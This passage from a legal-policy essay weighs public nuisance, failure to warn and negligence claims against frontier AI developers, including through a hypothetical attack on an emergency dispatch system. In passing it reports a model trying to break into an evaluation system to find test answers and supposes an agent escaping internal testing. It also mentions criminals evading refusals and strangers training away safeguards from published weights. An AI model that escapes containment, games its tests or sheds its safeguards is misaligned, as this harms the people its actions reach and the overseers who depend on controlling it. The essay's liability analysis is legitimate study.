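A criminal group could open an account, get around the model's refusals, and have it plan and carry out the attack. Porcaro notes that Anthropic disclosed a similar case in November 2025, in which state-sponsored hackers had used its model Claude to try to compromise American government systems.

A developer keeps a great deal of control over a model it runs for customers. Customers send requests and get answers, but they never hold the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. In the 2026 article *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan explains that the company can watch for suspicious requests, check customers' identities, retrain the model and cut off accounts. The control requirement should therefore be easier to meet here than it was in claims over paint or pills, though the company will argue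 that controlling the model doesn't give it control over the criminals who use it.

The criminals' choices also complicate causation. *AI Liability* (2024) reprints the key findings of a 2024 primer by RAND, a research organization. According to those findings, most American courts hold a defendant liable for carelessly enabling someone else to do harm if the harm was reasonably foreseeable. But some courts apply that test much more strictly than others, and some refuse to impose liability even for foreseeable misuse.

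The city's best evidence would be in the company's records. If a user spent a week asking how to get into dispatch systems, and the company's monitors flagged the requests but nobody acted, the developer's position would resemble that of the San Francisco pharmacies that filled suspicious prescriptions. Without such evidence, the city can show only that the model was capable of hacking and that its safeguards sometimes failed, which is true across the industry. The UK's AI Security Institute, whose findings Ramakrishnan quotes, has found weaknesses in the safeguards of every system it has tested. If knowing about imperfect safeguards were enough, every hosted model could prompt a nuisance suit, so a court would probably want proof that the company knew of a more specific problem and failed to address it.

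A warning to the criminals would be useless, and the dispatch center's staff already know that hackers exist. A phone call telling the staff that a particular account was attacking their system would have helped. A duty to make that call would resemble the one that the Tumbler Ridge families claim OpenAI owed, and it would also depend on the company noticing the danger in time.

Public nuisance fits this attack better. A judge could order stricter identity checks for dangerous capabilities and faster review of flagged accounts, both of which developers already know how to implement.

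Public nuisance fits badly when misuse injures people one at a time. The National Law Review describes a suit by a woman who says that an AI chatbot altered photographs of her, at users' request, to make them sexually explicit. She sued only the company that made the tool, and her claims include failure to warn and public nuisance. The users knew what they were asking for, so a warning would hardly have stopped them, and her injury, however serious, is private. Her negligence and defective design claims fit much better. Failure to warn works better when the person who needed the warning is the one who got hurt, as Michael Lines says he was.

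### Published weights that other people alter

A developer can also post a model's weights online for anyone to download. A stranger could then train a copy a little further to remove its refusals and run it on private computers. Ramakrishnan says this takes only modest technical skill and that the developer keeps no control over the published weights.

In Rhode Island or Oklahoma, the city would probably lose for that reason alone. *Controlling the Lead Paint Debate (2009)*, a law review note, argues that control was never a separate element of public nuisance, and that courts should treat it as one factor in deciding whether the defendant's conduct was a close enough cause of the harm. That approach makes more sense here. The developer has full control when it decides to publish the model, and it knows it cannot take it back. Excusing the developer because it lost control afterward would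 favor the riskier way of releasing a model.

California does not require control, but the city would still have trouble proving causation. The developer receives no records from the attacker's computers, so investigators may never learn which model was used. Even if they identify it, the company can argue that the attacker would otherwise have used another company's open model. The lead paint plaintiffs avoided a similar problem because the wrong was promoting a dangerous use, but a company that publishes weights is not promoting attacks on ambulance services. California's dry-cleaning decision is a closer comparison. Under its reasoning, a company is fairly safe from liability if it only publishes weights, like a maker that sold solvent without disposal instructions, but not if it also publishes a guide to removing the safeguards.

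A developer that publishes a model's weights surely knows that somebody will remove the safeguards. It may not know what the altered model can do, because people often find the best ways to draw out a model's abilities only after its release. A company that runs its own model can respond to such a discovery the same day, but one that has published the weights can use what it learns only when deciding whether to publish the next model.

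A court cannot retrieve the copies, but it could make the company pay into an abatement fund to strengthen emergency systems, much as the paint companies paid for repairs in houses they had no right to enter. An order before publication would achieve more. For example, a judge could require the company to give the model first to the people who run critical infrastructure, so they could find and repair weaknesses. Ramakrishnan reports that Anthropic has voluntarily released a powerful model this way.

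But an order that delayed publication of a model's weights would invite a free-speech defense, and a judge would have to consider what the public would lose. Outside researchers generally need the weights to study how a model works internally, and open models may also reduce the power of the few companies at the frontier.

A warning could help an honest customer, such as a hospital that builds a scheduling tool on the model and needs to know that further training can weaken the model's safeguards. The hospital might still have to sue for negligence, because product liability normally requires a commercial sale or distribution and many developers give their model weights away. The same warning could attract attackers by telling them that the safeguards can be weakened. Neither public nuisance nor failure to warn fits the dispatch attack well, though in California a nuisance claim might at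 least pay for better defenses.

### Harm during internal testing

If the model escaped from a test, no customer's or criminal's decision intervened between the developer's conduct and the attack. As in California's suit against OpenAI, the claim concerns an activity rather than a product, so most objections to product-based nuisance claims do not apply.

The city would still have to prove that the company knew its containment was inadequate. Earlier escapes would be the best evidence, and other organizations' experience would help. Porcaro cites the UK institute's report that a model given an impossible test tried to break into the institute's evaluation system to find the answers. A court could infer that the developer knew of such reports, as in the lead paint case.

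A failure-to-warn claim has little basis here. Ramakrishnan points out that product liability does not cover internal use, because the company has not sold or distributed anything. The developer might still have an ordinary duty of care to warn the city once it realized where its agent had gone. That duty would have been little help to Hugging Face, which discovered the July intrusion before OpenAI did.

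Public nuisance is the better claim. A judge can order one company to isolate its tests, have people monitor them, and stop them if an agent escapes. The state could also seek that order after a few minor escapes, without waiting for one that disables an ambulance service.

| | Developer's own service | Published weights | Internal testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public right | Strong for attacks on shared services, weak for harm to individuals | The same | Strong if the tests endanger networks in general |
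| Control | Continues throughout | Ends with publication | Complete until the escape |
| Causation | A criminal intervenes, but the company has records | Strangers intervene and may be impossible to trace | Direct |
| Best proof of knowledge | Flagged accounts | Tests with the safeguards removed | Earlier escapes |
| Useful order | Monitoring and identity checks | Early access for infrastructure operators, or a fund | Isolation, supervision and rules for stopping |
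| Better fit | Nuisance for shared services; warning claims for injured users | Neither, though nuisance is possible in California | Nuisance |

### What a company's own warnings prove

Unlike the paint makers, who concealed their product's dangers, AI developers often publicize theirs. Ramakrishnan cites a February 2025 report in which OpenAI said its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. In June 2026 OpenAI reported that one model could provide such help.

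Such statements can weaken a failure-to-warn claim because a maker does not have to warn of a danger that everybody already recognizes, and because a plaintiff who had read about the danger will struggle to show that another warning would have changed anything. But a general warning is not necessarily adequate. Lines could have read every interview in which an AI executive predicted disaster, and a technical report about biological weapons, without learning that a chatbot might encourage his delusions.

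In a nuisance case, the same statements are evidence of what the company knew, and specific statements are stronger evidence. An executive's prediction that AI could destroy civilization does not prove that anyone at the company knew a particular test was insecure. A published result about one model's hacking ability is better evidence, and an internal report that an agent escaped from that test on a particular date is better still. A warning specific enough to defeat a failure-to-warn claim will usually also help prove that the company knew of the danger.

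Warnings can also help a plaintiff who sues for negligence. RAND's primer notes that leading developers' precautions and public debate about misuse tend to show that misuse was foreseeable. It adds that a court might be less willing to call a new risk foreseeable if it has never caused harm.

Ramakrishnan argues that the prospect of liability can discourage developers from investigating and disclosing risks, even though society depends on them to discover those risks. The concern is serious because many experts consider disclosure especially useful. *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) reports on an early 2025 survey in which 24 US experts were skeptical of most of the 11 kinds of measures they considered, but rated incentives to find and disclose risks, along with voluntary safety standards, as the most promising.

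California's requirement of actual knowledge further discourages testing, because a company that never runs a test cannot know the result. Negligence law reduces this problem because it can hold a company liable for skipping a test that a careful company would have run. But even a negligence defendant may prefer not to have a damaging report in its files. Judges could reduce the incentive to avoid testing by treating prompt disclosure and repair as evidence that the company acted reasonably. Legislatures can go further and require disclosure, as California does for some serious incidents under SB 53.

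### A loss too large for any company to pay

Damages are supposed to make companies careful by charging them for the harm they cause. This works poorly when the harm exceeds what the company can pay. Suppose a developer worth $500 billion has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing a $10 trillion loss. The expected harm is $10 billion a year, but the developer's expected liability is at most $0.5 billion a year, because a court cannot collect more than the company has.

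Now suppose the developer could reduce the risk by spending money on containment (these figures are invented too):

| Containment | Yearly cost | Expected harm avoided | Expected liability avoided, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Halves the risk | $1 billion | $5 billion | $0.25 billion |
| Removes the risk | $3 billion | $10 billion | $0.5 billion |

Full containment is worthwhile for society, since it costs $3 billion and avoids $10 billion in expected harm. But a company that thinks only about liability won't pay for any containment, because even partial containment costs four times what it saves in liability. Real companies have other reasons to be careful, since they fear for their reputations and their executives presumably want to avoid a catastrophe too. Still, RAND's primer says that a company's limited assets may leave it with too little incentive to take care.

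Changing the legal claim does not fix this, because failure to warn, negligence and strict liability all lead to damages, and the company has the same $500 billion to pay them. Insurance could add to that sum, but the total would still be far below $10 trillion.

An abatement order issued before the harm occurs changes the company's choice because the company can afford $3 billion a year for containment, though it could never pay for the catastrophe. If it disobeys the order, the judge can impose penalties immediately.

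But the state would first have to get the order. A 1-in-1,000 yearly chance is about 1 percent over ten years, far below "highly probable". The state would need a judge who accepts Justice Ryan's view in the Illinois landfill case that a worse harm need not be as likely. Otherwise it would have to rely on smaller harms that have already occurred. The second approach is more promising, because isolation that keeps agents out of somebody's code database should also prevent some of the worse things they might do.

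Issuing an order also wouldn't show the judge which precautions work. If the company spent the money on measures that only halved the risk, $5 billion a year in expected harm would remain. The victims of a catastrophe would still go mostly uncompensated, and a competitor outside the case could keep taking the same risk.

### How far nuisance should reach

The main academic dispute over public nuisance grew out of suits about tobacco, paint and opioids, and some of its arguments apply to AI better than others. In *Suing the Tobacco and Lead Pigment Industries*, Gifford finds that courts have resisted using such litigation to solve public health problems. Gifford also argues that the remedy would probably not work even if a government won, and that these suits shift power over products from the legislature to the attorney general.

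The point about remedies is weaker for AI testing, because a developer can change its own tests, while a paint company cannot make a landlord repair a window. The point about judicial power is as strong as before, because if California wins, a judge will set rules for AI testing that the legislature could have written but did not.

In *The New Public Nuisance*, Merrill (2023) objects that modern public nuisance suits define the wrong extremely broadly, let prosecutors and judges decide what counts as a public right, seek large damages instead of orders to stop, and often involve private lawyers who take a share of the money. Merrill thinks this combination will deter some conduct too much and other conduct too little. California's suit against OpenAI clearly has the first two features. But it mainly seeks court orders and penalties, so the objection to large damages applies less to it than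 to the opioid suits.

Merrill would also limit public rights to protection from what economists call a public bad, a harm that nobody can confine to particular people and that does not lessen as it spreads. A deadly virus made with a model's help would qualify, but the delusions of separate chatbot users would not. Escaped agents are a less certain case because an organization can buy better defenses or disconnect its computers, though few hospitals can operate without a network for long.

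Kendrick (2023) doubts that a medieval legal claim would match a twentieth-century economic concept. In Kendrick's reading, older authorities also treated private injuries as public nuisances when they threatened enough people. In 1866, the highest court in Massachusetts said that private injuries could become so extensive in total that they were a wrong against the community. Gossip from the eavesdroppers on Blackstone's list of public nuisances would also hurt only particular people.

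That history might support a nuisance claim over thousands of injured ChatGPT users, but judges can't tell from it how many injuries are enough. Kendrick's account offers a more useful test, which is whether an activity puts a larger group at risk than it eventually injures. Careless testing does this even if an agent attacks only one company.

Kendrick also shows that governments could recover money for a public nuisance long before the tobacco suits. In 1884 Oliver Wendell Holmes, then a Massachusetts judge, upheld a jury award to a town against a company whose rebuilt dam had repeatedly flooded a public road. In a state that follows such cases, the city in the dispatch example could ask for the cost of restoring its system.

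Kendrick and Merrill disagree most about who should act when regulation is weak. Kendrick defends public nuisance as a response to weak regulation, and frontier AI is a good example of a weakly regulated field. Merrill answers that elected officials should settle disputed questions of social policy. Kendrick's view seems right for a company whose tests repeatedly endanger strangers, since courts have long dealt with dangerous neighbors. Merrill's is more convincing when plaintiffs ask a judge to decide whether anyone may build a more capable model.

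### Vagueness and fair notice

Merrill's other main objection is that people should be able to tell in advance what the law forbids, and "unreasonable interference" gives them very little idea. Even according to the Restatement (Second), a court outside the traditional categories and statutes is "acting without an established and recognized standard". Merrill asks whether phone makers commit a nuisance by contributing to distracted driving. Legislatures once gave much clearer notice, for example by declaring black currant bushes a public nuisance.

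A constitutional version of this argument would probably fail for OpenAI. The US Supreme Court strikes down laws that are too vague, but it has mostly limited that doctrine to criminal cases. It extended the doctrine to deportation in 2018, and Justice Neil Gorsuch argued separately that it should cover civil laws too. Vagueness challenges to nuisance laws usually fail, as one did in California's *Acuna* gang case. One exception came in 2003, when a New Jersey appeals court threw out a judgment that tree limbs hanging over a sidewalk were a public nuisance.

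Whether liability is fair is a separate question from whether it is constitutional, and the answer depends on what the plaintiff wants to punish. Developers don't need a more detailed statute to know that their agents should not break into strangers' computers, because computer crime laws already forbid people to do so. They have less notice that publishing weights could be a nuisance, because officials and researchers have openly disagreed about whether it does more good than harm. A company could publish a model in good faith and then face a nuisance claim. Companies have the least notice that continuing to develop advanced models might itself be unlawful, since governments have known about that work for years and have not banned it.

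Vagueness is also a bigger problem for penalties than for orders. A penalty punishes the company for failing to predict what a judge would find unreasonable, while under an order the company learns what it must do from now on, if the judge writes the order clearly. An injunction that simply banned "unsafe testing" would repeat the statute's vagueness.

A legislature could solve most of this. Merrill accepts that the objection disappears if a statute declares particular conduct a public nuisance. Maryland has done this for some conduct by the gun industry. California could do the same for testing a model's hacking abilities without specified containment, and developers would then know what the law prohibits.

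### Negligence as the main alternative

Public nuisance gets little attention in the literature on AI liability. RAND's *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages* gives it about two of its 65 pages, far less than it gives negligence. The primer finds that developers already have a general duty to take reasonable care not to injure people or property, even if no legislature ever passes an AI liability law. What counts as reasonable depends heavily on industry practice. If most developers isolate their tests, a company that does not will struggle to show that it was careful. Companies and industry bodies can therefore raise the legal standard for everyone by adopting and publicizing better methods.

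Ramakrishnan, who co-wrote the primer, defends negligence as the main doctrine for frontier AI. It is the only form of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing law. It can cover harm from hosted models, published weights, stolen weights and internal tests, many of which product liability does not cover. A court deciding a negligence case can also consider a model's benefits to people other than the developer and its customers. Under strict liability, a company might withhold a model that helps hospitals defend themselves, because it would pay for every misuse but collect only part of the benefit.

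Ramakrishnan also sees two gaps. The first is that negligence law usually gives no remedy for purely financial or emotional injury, so if a company's AI sales agent defrauds a consumer, the consumer might have no claim against the developer. He proposes that courts recognize a duty to take care that AI agents do not act in ways that would be crimes or intentional torts if a person did them. The second is that a plaintiff may find it expensive to show what the developer did wrong. He would let a jury infer carelessness from sufficiently bad behavior by the model, such as encouraging a child's suicide.

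For the families in the dispatch example, negligence is a better claim than public nuisance or failure to warn. They suffered physical harm, they want compensation, and a negligence claim does not require them to prove that the company actually knew its containment was poor. Negligence is less suited to a state that wants to stop dangerous tests before anyone is hurt, because a negligence plaintiff usually needs an injury first. Negligence can therefore compensate the victims while public nuisance addresses any continuing danger.

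Other proposals would go further than either. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* favors strict liability, as Porcaro does. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, proposed a model state law that would impose strict liability on frontier developers while leaving negligence and other claims in place. Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Untangling AI Liability*, would apply different doctrines to different kinds of AI harm. An article in Lawfare recommends combining review before release with product liability afterward, as the United States does for drugs. Ramakrishnan himself concludes that tort law is not enough and that regulation is urgent. He is probably right, since a regulator can set the same rule for every company without waiting for somebody to sue.

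### Federal preemption of state AI law

All these state-law claims could fail if federal law overrode them. As of early December 2026, Congress had not passed a general law preempting state regulation of AI. Federal attempts to do so have so far come mainly from the executive branch, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). An executive order of December 2025 told the US attorney general to create a task force to challenge state AI laws, and threatened some states' broadband funding. In March the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

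In July the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a statement that a law like Colorado's AI Act is preempted where it conflicts with federal regulation. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law. Courts have not settled the question. Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's law, but in May, before any court ruled, the state replaced it with a weaker one that is mostly about notice.

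These efforts mainly target laws written for AI. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) counts more than 1,200 AI bills in state legislatures in 2025, almost 150 of which became law. Public nuisance and failure to warn are older and apply to everyone, so they are harder to present as state AI regulation.

The leading bill in Congress reflects that difference. In June, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described an early draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act in July, with Trahan among the cosponsors. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the act would set national standards for transparency, independent audits and incident reporting. It would bar states from imposing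 new substantive obligations on developers in those areas but preserve generally applicable law.

A suit over an attack on a dispatch system should survive under that wording, but a resulting court order might be more vulnerable. If California won an injunction requiring OpenAI to hire an outside auditor and report every escape, the company could argue that the state had used a general law to impose the obligations that the act forbids. The state could answer that the obligations came from the company's violation of an existing law rather than from a new rule for AI developers. Congress could prevent this dispute by specifying whether the savings clause covers court orders.

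The bill may change before that matters. On November 19 Trahan called for "floor preemption", under which state laws would survive if they protected people more than the federal act did. Democrats will control the House from January, and Broadband Breakfast reports that the bill's drafters are rewriting it to protect stronger state rules. Courts might then have to decide whether a nuisance injunction protects people more than a federal standard does. That is easy if both concern the same audit, but much harder if a judge has ordered a kind of containment that isn't in the federal act.
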